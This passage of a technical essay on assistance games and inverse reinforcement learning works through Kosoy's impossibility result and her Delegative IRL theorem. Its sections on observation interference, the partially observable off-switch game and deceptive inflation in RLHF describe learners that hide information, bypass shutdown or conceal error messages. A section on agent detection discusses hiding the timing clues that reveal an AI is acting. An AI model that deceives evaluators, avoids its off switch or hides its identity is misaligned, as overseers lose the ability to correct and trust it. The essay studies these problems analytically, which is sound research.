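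Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is harder to avoid, because it also covers planners that turn rewards into lessons. The same sequence of left and right turns could come from someone who uses the code correctly or from someone who reverses every digit and wants something else. An assistance game rules out the second person by assuming that the human maximises the shared reward. That assumption is plausible for the woman in the corridor but less so for the man who eats chocolate every night. If he taught a robot to buy chocolate, the robot would still have to decide whether he was teaching it what he wants or acting out of weakness.

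In Kosoy's cryptographic environment, signals have a price. Announcing the hidden bit α through the choice of which message to open costs the demonstrator 3/8 in a single episode, or 3/4 if the Adversary anticipates it. In the version where the learner can't discover α by practising, knowing it earns 3/4 more per episode than guessing. If the learner takes over in the next episode and each episode counts for γ times the one before, the announcement brings a future gain of

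(3/4)·γ/(1 − γ).

This exceeds a loss of 3/8 if γ is above 1/3, and a loss of 3/4 if γ is above 1/2, so even a fairly impatient demonstrator would accept the loss to send the signal. Kosoy thinks this defeats the impossibility result only superficially.

### Kosoy's objections to signalling

Kosoy's first objection is that the human would have to observe the learner and adapt her code to it, which is too much to ask of a fallible person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. In its game, the human has a preference that may change from round to round. Each round, she takes an action, the learner sees it and responds, and both see the resulting reward. Her actions work like the buttons on a remote control, and the learner's policy assigns a function to each button.

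With 10 possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The researchers avoid searching through them all by relying on the diminishing returns from adding functions to a remote control. Their algorithms guarantee a total reward close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The researchers also prove that no feasible algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless fast randomised methods can solve every problem in NP. Finding a good code can thus be computationally hard even when both players cooperate.

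The human's algorithm uses only her own past preferences, not the learner's responses, so only the learner adapts. The players don't need to agree on a code in advance, but it helps. If they start with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions into learner policies, halving the average shortfall from the 63 percent takes about four times as many rounds, compared with about 16 times as many without the table.

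This shows that the human doesn't have to watch the learner, but she still has to solve an optimisation problem before each action. The learner also sees the reward in every round, which it doesn't in IRL, so in practice someone would have to rate each response. The guarantee also requires nature to fix the sequence of preferences in advance, so it does not cover an environment that reacts to the players as Kosoy's does.

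Kosoy also objects that people can't formalise their preferences. The best reply is that teaching doesn't require a formal description. The woman who walks through the garden shows that she likes it without giving it a number, and a person can often recognise a mistake without knowing how to state the rule it breaks. But this reply works only for signals with a natural connection to what she wants. In the cryptographic environment, encryption removes that connection and leaves only an arbitrary code. To convey everything she values in such a code, she would need to know what to encode.

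### Building houses with real people

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on small problems, often with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and a learner build a house together in a version of the computer game Minecraft, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both receive a reward of 1 for each block placed or removed correctly and −1 for each mistake.

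A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the learner placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a learner might stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Their method trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, then uses these predictions to plan.

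They trained the learner with a simulated human, based on recordings of five people and combined with a planning algorithm. They also trained two other learners for comparison. One predicts what the human would do next, like software that completes a programmer's code, and the other also imitates an expert helper. In tests with the simulated human on new houses, about 90 percent of each house was finished in every condition:

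| Learner | Building actions by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people then built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and then they built it in random order alone, with the imitating learner, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating learner and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the other misplaced ones.

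This is good evidence that a learner can infer a complicated goal from ordinary actions and corrections while it helps. It is less informative about teaching, because the simulated human used in training followed a fixed policy and never adapted to the learner. The participants also had a blueprint to follow, so the study did not test whether the method could infer what people want when they are unsure themselves.

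### Learners that hide information

So far both players have seen the whole state, but in reality the human and the learner often know different things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a learner that fully shares the human's reward would ever hide information from her. It defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the environment and the reward but tell her more.

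Such a learner may hide things to communicate what it knows. Suppose the human must install one of ten versions of a program. She can see which versions are available, but only the learner knows which are compatible with her other software. It can't send her messages, but it can remove versions from her list. The best it can do is remove the incompatible ones, so that she can safely pick any version that remains. If it could tell her which version to install, it would not have to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues prove that the learner also has no need to interfere when it knows nothing that the human doesn't.

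The shorter list contains less information by itself, but not necessarily if she knows the learner's rule, because she can then also tell from the list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference when they judge interference by the learner's whole policy instead of its single actions.

The learner may also hide information to find out what the human wants. Suppose the human is choosing between two computers without graphics processors. The learner will later book a computer for her, so it needs to learn whether she would like one with a graphics processor. It can alter the description of one computer so that the computer seems to have a graphics processor, and see which she picks. Amin and Singh's learner ran experiments by changing the environment, whereas this one changes only what the human sees. The learner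 wouldn't need the trick if she used her choice as a code for her preference, or if the two could talk and she answered a question.

Finally, hiding information can make a decision easier for a noisily rational human. Suppose one of two settings is better than the other, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual tells her the exact difference, while a short summary tells her only which setting is better, by 4 on average. At β = 1 the summary earns her 4 × 0.982 = 3.93, and the manual earns her

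½ × 1 × 0.731 + ½ × 7 × 0.999 = 3.86.

The manual does worse because the human is careless when she knows that little is at stake. But the summary is better only when β is above about 0.77. Below that, the human is more erratic and does better with the manual, because knowing that 7 is at stake makes her much more careful.

In a simulation with five products, the human saw one part of each product's value, and the learner saw the other part for some products. When the learner had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. Hiding some products became more beneficial as the learner's private information increased. If the human chose almost at random, the learner did best by hiding all but one product, effectively choosing for her.

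The human benefits in all these cases because Emmons and colleagues assume that the learner shares her reward exactly. A learner that is mistaken about what she wants might remove the version she needs, and the shortened list would look just as normal.

### The off switch

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a learner would let a human switch it off. In their game, the learner can act, shut itself down or wait for the human's approval. If the human is rational and knows everything relevant, a learner that is unsure what she wants loses nothing by waiting. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues show that a learner with private information can lose by waiting.

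In their example, a learner has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the learner knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Human's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

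Not running the code is worth 0. If the learner always waits, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The best pair of policies earns 7/4. In that pair, the learner runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, which the human approves only on version 2.0. Both players know all the payoffs, so the learner avoids the off switch because it knows whether the code is old or new and she doesn't, not because it is unsure about her preferences.

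Giving the human more information can make the learner wait less often. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three system versions in which the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number. The learner always waits, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the best payoff rises to 4/3, but the learner now runs one type of code without asking. Giving the learner a limited ability to send messages can also make it wait less often, but if it can tell her everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again.

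These policies maximise the human's payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. If it doesn't, a learner that bypasses the off switch to maximise that function may remove her chance to correct the error.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of outputs and the learner infers a reward from their choices. If a noisily rational evaluator sees everything that happens and β is known, the choices determine, up to a constant, the total reward of every possible run. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the evaluator sees only part of each run and has to guess the rest.

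A learner that ignores this limitation is rewarded for runs that look good to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that is best at looking good but not best by the true reward must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than an optimal policy would. For example, the learner might hide error messages while installing software. In overjustification, the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, like a student who spends a whole meeting with a supervisor on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

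An assistance game creates different incentives because the learner shares the human's reward. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, the learner attempts an installation that succeeds half of the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, she can't tell whether it worked, so she does best to skip the experiment and earn 0. With a log, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 1/2 on average. The learner therefore turns the log on, which reveals its own failures.

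Correctly modelling the evaluator's beliefs can also help, but it doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the learner hid error messages, and the evaluator considers both equally likely. If an open success is worth 6 to her and one with hidden errors is worth 2, she values the log at 4. Values of −2 for an open success and 10 for one with hidden errors have the same average, so they predict the same choices in every comparison. A learner that settled on those values would hide the messages every time.

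More generally, Lang and colleagues prove that the learner cannot distinguish two reward functions if the difference between their total rewards has the same average under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever she observes. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change the best policy even in a fixed environment. They also prove that when the total reward is ambiguous only by a constant, a small error in the learner's model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred totals.

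Lang and colleagues tested this on two simulated installation tasks with two settings each. Standard training never found the optimal policy. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four cases and hid the error messages in the other. They attribute that failure to ambiguity about the reward that the evaluator's choices did not resolve. The choices also left the reward ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck.

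## Swapping control, and whether the environment can tell who acts

Kosoy's own way around her cryptographic result does not rely on signals from the demonstrator. Instead, the demonstrator and the learner take turns playing the demonstrator's role, and the learner decides whose turn it is. Whether this helps depends on what the environment can respond to. Let h be the record of actions and observations so far, a the next action, and c the party that chose it. With visible control, the chance of the next observation o can depend on all three:

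P(o | h, a, c).

With hidden control, it has the form

P(o | h, a),

where h does not record who chose the earlier actions either. The same actions then have the same consequences, whoever takes them.

### When the Gamemaster sees who is playing

In Kosoy's construction, a learner that plays an episode itself knows both messages, so it learns α as soon as the hidden coin β comes up 0 and the two test bits agree. If the environment can tell who acts, the Gamemaster prevents this by setting β = 1 whenever the learner plays. Its responses to the learner then do not depend on α, and encryption still hides α in the demonstrator's episodes. The learner can't infer α from its score either, because it never sees its score. A guessing learner therefore keeps earning 3/4 per episode instead of 3/2, however long it and the demonstrator take turns.

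This assumes that control changes only between episodes and that the demonstrator's messages stay private. If the demonstrator showed the learner both messages after an episode, the learner could compute both test bits and immediately know α.

### When it does not

Kosoy states that the impossibility result fails if the environment cannot tell who is in control, but she does not work out how quickly the learner succeeds. The calculation below follows from the rules of her construction.

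A Gamemaster that can't tell the players apart has to toss the same fair coin for both. On average, half of the learner's own episodes therefore give α away. The chance that the learner still does not know α after k of its own episodes is

2⁻ᵏ,

which is about 3 percent after five episodes and one in a thousand after ten. Learning is also cheap. When β = 0, a guessing learner earns as much as the demonstrator would, so it loses reward only in episodes with β = 1 that come before the first one with β = 0. On average there is one such episode, and it costs 3/4. With visible control, the learner loses that amount every time it plays.

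The Gamemaster can't solve this problem by changing the coin. If it always set β = 1, the learner's own episodes would reveal nothing, but the demonstrator could always open a message whose test bit equals α, and a watcher could read α from the first episode. The Gamemaster must know who is playing to hide α in both cases, because it needs β = 0 in half of the demonstrator's episodes and β = 1 in all of the learner's.

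This calculation works because the environment's responses depend on α. The Gamemaster knows α and reveals it through those responses, so the learner doesn't even have to watch the demonstrator. It is as if the learner went to the restaurant disguised as the woman, and the cook offered it only the dish she dislikes. A cook who didn't know her taste could not reveal it. In most environments, only the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward function, so the learner needs a method that also uses those choices.

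### Switching at random

Kosoy sketches such a method. In each episode, the learner picks one of four options at random:

1. It plays as a demonstrator with α = 0 would.
2. It plays as a demonstrator with α = 1 would.
3. It lets the demonstrator play.
4. It plays as well as it can with what it knows so far.

It then compares the results of the first three. The cryptographic environment shows how this could work. The table gives the share of episodes in which the opened message has a test bit of 1, again derived from the construction:

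| | Demonstrator plays | Learner imitates α = 0 | Learner imitates α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden control, α = 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Hidden control, α = 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Visible control, either α | 50% | 0% | 100% |

When control is hidden, only the correct imitation matches the demonstrator. Neither imitation matches when control is visible, and the results are then the same for both values of α.

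The choice of who plays each episode has to be random. If the learner played every second episode, the Gamemaster could set β = 1 in those episodes without seeing who was playing. Even with a random choice, the Gamemaster can recognise a wrong imitation once a player opens a message whose test bit is not α when the other message's test bit is α. But by then it has already published the test strings, and the mistake doesn't help it predict who will play next.

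An argument suggests that the idea should also work in other environments. Suppose there are only a few possible reward functions, the learner knows how a demonstrator with each one would play, and episodes do not affect one another. The learner can score every recorded episode under each reward function and keep only the imitations whose average scores match the demonstrator's under all of them. The correct imitation passes this test because, with hidden control, the environment responds to it exactly as it does to the demonstrator. Any other imitation that passes earns as much as the demonstrator under the true reward function, so choosing it does no harm. With visible control, the environment can respond differently to the learner and the demonstrator, so even the correct imitation can fail the test.

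This only brings the learner up to the demonstrator's level. The fourth option is meant to take it beyond that, which is why Kosoy considers her approach significantly stronger than imitation. She thinks a feasible learner can probably have good guarantees in arbitrary environments with hidden control, but she left the details to future work. In the comments she made the stronger claim, without proof, that algorithms with a non-trivial bound on average regret exist.

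Two problems are hard to solve. A learner can't try out every type of demonstrator if there are billions of possible reward functions, and where mistakes are permanent, imitating the wrong type even once may do too much harm. For example, a learner that serves a woman peanuts to test whether she likes them could kill her if she is allergic. Kosoy's later theorem about delegating actions to an advisor deals with permanent mistakes, and its definitions assume hidden control, but it does not limit the learner's computing time.

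### Control that is only partly hidden

Kosoy acknowledges that no real environment is completely isolated from the device that switches control. She suggests that approximate isolation may be enough, and gives the example of a Twitter account that either a human or an AI controls.

In her own environment, we can calculate how much a partial leak matters. Suppose the Gamemaster guesses who is playing before it publishes the test strings, and each guess is right with probability q, independently of the others. It sets β = 1 whenever it guesses that the learner is playing. To keep α hidden from a watcher, it still needs β = 0 in half of the demonstrator's episodes, so when it guesses that the demonstrator is playing, it sets β = 0 with probability 1/(2q). The learner then gets β = 0 in a share (1 − q)/(2q) of its own episodes:

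| Guesses that are right | Learner's episodes with β = 0 | Average number of own episodes needed to learn α |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 33% | 3 |
| 90% | 5.6% | 18 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 198 |
| 100% | 0% | never succeeds |

This supports Kosoy's suggestion, at least for this environment. Even a Gamemaster that correctly identifies who is acting 99 percent of the time only delays the learner. But this assumes that the Gamemaster's errors are independent. If something always reveals that the learner is acting, the learner never learns α.

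### What gives the learner away

Current AI systems are easy to recognise on websites. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and write in a forum on a test website. A classifier that used only typing, scrolling and mouse movements identified almost every session correctly. Three of the agents pasted their text instead of typing it, and others left only 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, far less than any person. A commercial detection service from Cloudflare caught only one of the seven agents, so whether control is visible also depends on how thoroughly the environment checks.

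These clues have little to do with what the agents decide. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested the idea that agents can be detected because they pause to think and then act in bursts. None of the four measures based on this idea was necessary for detection. The frequency of mouse events and the variation in click length were enough. A shared account could remove such clues if the human and the AI both sent their messages through a program that posts them at fixed times.

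Hiding the timing of actions is not enough to hide who chose them, because the choices themselves are harder to disguise. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which of 14 language models was using a website. Every model used the same browsing software, and the classifier scored up to 96 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Random delays between actions made it much less accurate, but it largely recovered after retraining on delayed sessions, when it relied more on features such as where the model clicked. The study compared models only with one another, not with people.

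An observer needs labelled examples to learn to tell who is acting. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one browsing program did little better than chance on another, and that models missing from the training data were difficult to detect. Training such a classifier is much harder if nobody outside a shared account learns which messages came from the AI.

Whether the environment can tell who acts also depends on the kind of action. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) asked 647 people to distinguish human decisions in simple games from ChatGPT's. The participants could do so only when they also saw written reasons for the decisions. This is a problem for Kosoy's Twitter example, because an account that publishes text reveals much more than one that only chooses between two buttons.

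A change in skill can also reveal who is acting. If an average chess player's account suddenly plays like a grandmaster, the opponent will suspect that someone else has taken over. The formal definition of hidden control allows the opponent to respond to better moves, since moves are actions. But a suspicious opponent may also play differently in later games, including those the learner needs for its comparison. In those games, the learner has to copy the demonstrator's mistakes as well as their strengths, so it needs a model of the demonstrator's irrationality. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, it can't get this model from behaviour alone.

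### A duty to disclose

European Union law now often requires visible control when an AI deals with people. Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a later amendment postponed only some of its duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). The postponed duties include marking AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so this grace period has ended.

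If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this applies to bots on social networks and to agents that negotiate or write messages for someone. Such agents should disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. When a service mixes human and AI replies, it must disclose which replies come from the AI, unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them.

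Kosoy's method could work with a weaker disclosure, such as "a human or an AI may be writing", which doesn't reveal whose turn it is. However, the guidelines reject general notices, such as a statement that a website's services use AI, as not specific enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but if a shared account followed them, people could see whether the human or the AI was in control.

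The rules do not cover systems built and used only for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. Exchanges between machines are also exempt if their output is not meant to reach a person, so a learner that takes turns with a homeowner in setting the heating does not have to identify itself to the boiler as an AI.

### How people treat a partner they know is a machine

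Visible control is a problem only if the environment responds differently to the two parties. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested this with 698 people who played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Half played with a bot and half with a human, and the researchers told some players in each group the truth about which they were playing with and told others the opposite. This separates the effect of what people believe about a partner from the effect of how the partner plays.

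The bots were slightly better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing bots. Disclosure reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference. Because people cooperated less with them, bots that disclosed their nature came to expect lower payoffs than those that did not, which made them less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A learner faces the same risk when people can see that it is in control, because it learns from its own turns how people treat machines rather than how they treat the demonstrator.

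More recent experiments often find the same "machine penalty", though the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) stresses that it depends on the situation. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain over points in groups of three. Every player was human, but some were labelled as AI to the others. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less per round. The gap was nearly as large when the instructions said the AI was acting for a human, which is how a learner on a shared account would appear.

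Chat can remove the penalty without making people treat the two partners alike. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, most of them with GPT-5.2. A chat before each game raised cooperation with the AI from 49 to 84 percent. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated with the AI at least as often as with a human, but their strategies differed. Against a human, the most common strategy, used by an estimated 40 percent, was tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move. Against the AI, nobody seemed to use tit-for-tat, and an estimated 40 percent cooperated whatever the partner did. Players cooperated so often that the data do not separate these strategies cleanly, and some players may have been reacting to how the AI played rather than to the fact that it was an AI. Still, a learner that tried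 selfish moves in this setting might wrongly conclude that the human demonstrator could make them without facing retaliation.

Dvorak and colleagues ran the experiment closest to hidden control, in which 2,905 people played five games with a partner who might let ChatGPT decide. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56 percent of players cooperated when they knew a human was deciding, compared with 49 percent when they knew ChatGPT was. In another game, the share who trusted their partner fell from 74 to 62 percent. But when players knew only that their partner might have delegated the decision, they behaved much as they did towards a human, even though partners delegated 41 percent of their decisions. Hidden control may therefore not require deception, because people can know that an AI sometimes acts as long as they don't know when.

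In all these experiments, the difference in treatment is much smaller than in Kosoy's environment. A learner that knows disclosure lowers cooperation by ten points can correct for it, but Kosoy's learner can't make a similar correction because the Gamemaster's responses to it contain no information about α. For people, then, visible control probably makes learning slower and less accurate but not impossible.

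### Recognising the demonstrator's actions

The learner also has to know who acted. Michael Cohen's *IRL in General Environments* points out that accounts of IRL often do not explain how a learner would turn raw observations into a record of the human's actions and options. In the discussion of the proposal, Cohen conceded that he had overgeneralised about how people describe IRL, but said he couldn't recall anyone presenting an IRL idea and warning that this problem might defeat the whole approach.

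Suppose the woman at the restaurant prefers soup, and on 100 evenings when she chooses for herself, she orders soup on 70 and fish on the other 30. A learner that has wrongly inferred that she prefers fish orders it for her on another 100 evenings. The restaurant's records show 130 orders of fish and 70 of soup. If the learner treats all of these as her choices, they will appear to confirm its mistake, and the false evidence will grow stronger the more often it orders for her.

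Kosoy's learner avoids this because it decides who plays and can keep a log, which must stay private because an environment that could read it could tell who was acting. But a learner that starts from old records has no such log, and many records of human behaviour now include actions by AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) advises researchers who run online studies to record keystrokes and mouse movements to spot answers that did not come from a person. The same clues can reveal the learner to its environment. Removing them from a shared account would better hide who is in control, but would also make the account's history harder to learn from without the log.

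Even with a correct log, the learner still has to work out what counts as an action. If a camera shows the woman knocking over her soup, the learner has to decide whether she did it on purpose. If she eats fish, the learner has to know whether soup was on the menu. If she approves a reply that an AI drafted, the reply is partly her choice and partly the AI's. The European guidelines treat a properly reviewed reply as coming from the human, but for a learner it is weaker evidence than a reply she wrote herself, because it shows only that she found the draft good enough to send.

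## Delegating actions to an advisor: Kosoy's learning theorem

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy addresses the permanent harm that random switching may cause. At every step, the learner either acts or delegates the choice to the demonstrator, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, and watches what she does. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, but the learner knows neither and never sees a reward.

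Although this is an assistance game, the advisor doesn't have to teach. Her ordinary choices show the learner which actions are good and which it should never try.

### How the definition hides control

Consider a machine with three buttons. One pays a reward of 1, one does nothing, and one breaks the machine for good. Let H be the full record so far, including who pressed each button, and let h be the same record with the names erased. If the learner presses button a, the chance of the next observation o is

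P(o | h, a).

If it delegates, the chance that the advisor presses b and that o follows is

π(b | H) · P(o | h, b),

where π is the advisor's policy. Both formulas use the same P and the erased record h, so control is hidden. The reward also depends only on h. Three steps might look like this:

| Step | Learner | Advisor | Entry in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delegates | presses button 2 | button 2 |
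| 2 | presses button 2 | – | button 2 |
| 3 | delegates | presses button 3 | button 3 |

The advisor's policy depends on the full record, so she may know who acted.

It matters that the environment responds the same way whoever is in control, because the learner treats an action that is safe for the advisor as safe for itself. That would be wrong if, for example, a bank froze an account whenever software logged in. The reward also ignores who acted, which excludes some ordinary preferences. A woman who enjoys playing the piano loses that enjoyment if the learner plays it for her, but a reward that depends only on h gives both performances the same value.

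### How rational the advisor must be

Kosoy gives a reward n steps away the weight e^(−n/t), where t is the time scale. At t = 1,000, this is a discount factor of about 0.999. She divides by the sum of the weights, so values always lie between 0 and 1. The loss of an action is the value it gives up:

loss(h, a) = V(h) − Q(h, a),

where V(h) is the best achievable value after h and Q(h, a) is the value of action a, as before. On this scale, wasting one step with the idle button costs about 1/t, and breaking the machine costs almost 1.

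An advisor is strictly β-rational if, for every record and every action,

π(a | H) ≤ e^(−β·loss(h, a)) · π(a* | H),

where a* is the action she takes most often in that situation. Here β measures rationality, as it does for a noisily rational demonstrator, and has nothing to do with the Gamemaster's hidden coin. The condition implies that her most frequent action is always optimal. If it had a positive loss, its probability would have to be smaller than itself.

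The rationality β(t) may depend on the time scale t, and the theorem requires it to grow faster than t^(2/3). Under this condition, the advisor can make small mistakes often but must almost never make irreversible ones. For example, if t is one million and β is t^(2/3), or 10,000, an action that wastes one step can be 99 percent as frequent as the best one. An action that destroys all future value can have a probability of at most e^(−10,000), which has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point.

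Kosoy compares this with an advisor who picks actions noisily according to the next reward, in an environment where the reward depends only on the last action and observation. That advisor's β grows in proportion to t, which is more than the theorem requires. But few people are as careful about disasters as the formula requires.

### Advisors who become corrupt

An advisor may stop being a reliable guide, for example if someone steals the tablet on which she enters her choices or if the learner manipulates her. Kosoy calls this corruption, and the theorem allows for it on two conditions. First, it must be possible to avoid corruption for a period that grows faster than t while keeping nearly all of the value. Second, until corruption happens, the advisor must act as if the worst possible policy would follow corruption. She would then be as reluctant to leave the tablet where a thief could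 take it as to cause a lasting disaster.

Kosoy considers the second condition much too strong in general, because by the time of the theft the learner may know enough to notice it and manage without her. A commenter objected that the first condition counts a brick in the face in round 2 as avoided even if the learner fails to dodge it. The objection assumes that the learner has to avoid the event only for a short period, but the definition requires a period longer than t, so a policy that gets hit in round 2 doesn't qualify.

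A follow-up post, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, also covers partial corruption. It describes the advisor by the losses she acts on, which may differ from the true ones. Whatever policy the learner follows, these losses must add up to at least the true total, on average and in the long run. If corruption makes her underrate every later loss by up to δ, she must have overrated the losses leading into it by about δ·t in total, giving the learner good reason to avoid corruption. The simplest case is an advisor who never takes the action that leads to corruption.

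### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the learner has a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes an environment, a reward function and an advisor who is β(t)-rational for that reward function. If β(t)/t^(2/3) grows without limit, there is a policy for each t such that

best achievable value − learner's value → 0 as t → ∞,

whichever hypothesis is true. A Bayesian learner that initially gives every hypothesis some probability, and then maximises its expected value, also achieves this.

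One reader asked how this could be true when a noisy advisor always has some chance of breaking the machine. With a fixed chance p, the expected loss would never fall below about p times the total value. Kosoy replied that both policies may depend on t. An advisor with more future to lose is more careful, so her chance of breaking the machine goes to zero. The theorem thus compares a series of advisors, each more careful and with a longer future than the last, rather than following one person over time.

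In the proof, Kosoy starts with N equally likely hypotheses and a learner that repeats three steps:

1. It updates the probability of each hypothesis and discards any whose probability has fallen below t^(−1/3).
2. It calculates the expected loss of every action, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.
3. If some action has an expected loss below 1/(β·t^(1/3)), it takes the action with the smallest expected loss. Otherwise it delegates.

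The chance that the learner ever discards the true hypothesis is at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3), which goes to zero.

The learner delegates only when no action is good enough under all the hypotheses it takes seriously. Under each of these hypotheses, the advisor would avoid the actions that are bad there, so her choice helps the learner tell them apart. Kosoy measures the learner's uncertainty by its entropy, which starts at ln N and can't fall below zero. Each delegation reduces the entropy on average by at least a constant times the square of β multiplied by the threshold, which comes to t^(−2/3). The expected number of delegations is therefore at most proportional to t^(2/3)·ln N.

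The expected loss from each delegation is small because the advisor rarely takes an action with a large loss. An action with loss x contributes at most x·e^(−βx) to the expected loss, and this bound never exceeds 1/(eβ).

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of loss, as a commenter explains. Suppose the threshold were 1/(β·t^(1/k)) for some number k. About t steps matter, so the learner's own actions could lose up to about t^(1−1/k)/β. The learner would delegate about t^(2/k) times, for a total loss of about t^(2/k)/β. Increasing k raises the threshold, which makes delegation rarer but the learner's own mistakes larger. With k = 2, delegation loses as much as t/β. The two losses are equal at k = 3, where both are about t^(2/3)/β. They go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

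The argument covers a finite list. Kosoy extends it by proving that a learner can handle a countable list if it can handle every finite part.

### The example with three buttons

The machine is based on an example that Kosoy gives in the comments. There are six ways to assign the three effects to the buttons, so the learner starts with six hypotheses. The advisor almost never presses the button that breaks the machine, so the learner soon knows which one to avoid. The other two are harder to tell apart because the idle button wastes only one step, and an advisor who is barely rational enough for the theorem presses it almost as often as the one that gives reward. Acting alone, the advisor earns little more than half of the possible reward.

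The learner delegates for about t^(2/3) steps, counts how often she presses each button, and then presses the most frequent one forever. The following figures are calculated for β(t) = t^(3/4), which grows slightly faster than the theorem requires, and for an advisor who makes as many mistakes as this β allows:

| Time scale t | Advisor's value alone | Steps delegated | Learner finds the paying button | Learner's value |
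|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 464 | 86% | 84% |
| 100 million | 50.25% | 215,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 trillion | 50.03% | 100 million | almost certain | 99.99% |

The advisor gets worse as t grows, and the learner gets better. The gap between her two frequencies is about β/(2t). Over t^(2/3) steps, chance typically moves the observed gap by about t^(−1/3). The real gap is therefore larger than the noise by a factor of about

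β/(2·t^(2/3)),

which grows without limit exactly when the theorem's condition holds.

Kosoy's learner outperforms the advisor because it assumes that the action she takes most often is best. A learner that always delegated, or that took each action as often as she does, would only match her reward. Kosoy notes that the theorem still holds, with small changes, if every delegation carries a penalty, such as one for using the advisor's time.

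### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem guarantees low regret, but not that the learner will identify the reward function. Suppose two hypotheses agree that the woman likes the study best but disagree about whether the kitchen or the garden comes next. While the study is open, going there has no loss under either hypothesis, so the learner has no reason to delegate. If painters close the study permanently, going to either of the other rooms has a considerable expected loss, so the learner delegates and she walks to the room she prefers. The learner can leave this ambiguity unresolved until then only because she is still there to resolve it. If someone moved the learner to another house without her, it would face the same ambiguity as a learner that had only watched her.

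The assumption about the advisor's rationality is harder to defend. Every hypothesis on the list pairs a reward function with an advisor who is rational for it. This excludes the negation of the true pair, but it is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour. The assumption also excludes the man who gives in to chocolate every night, so delegating more choices to him would only make the learner more confident that he wants it.

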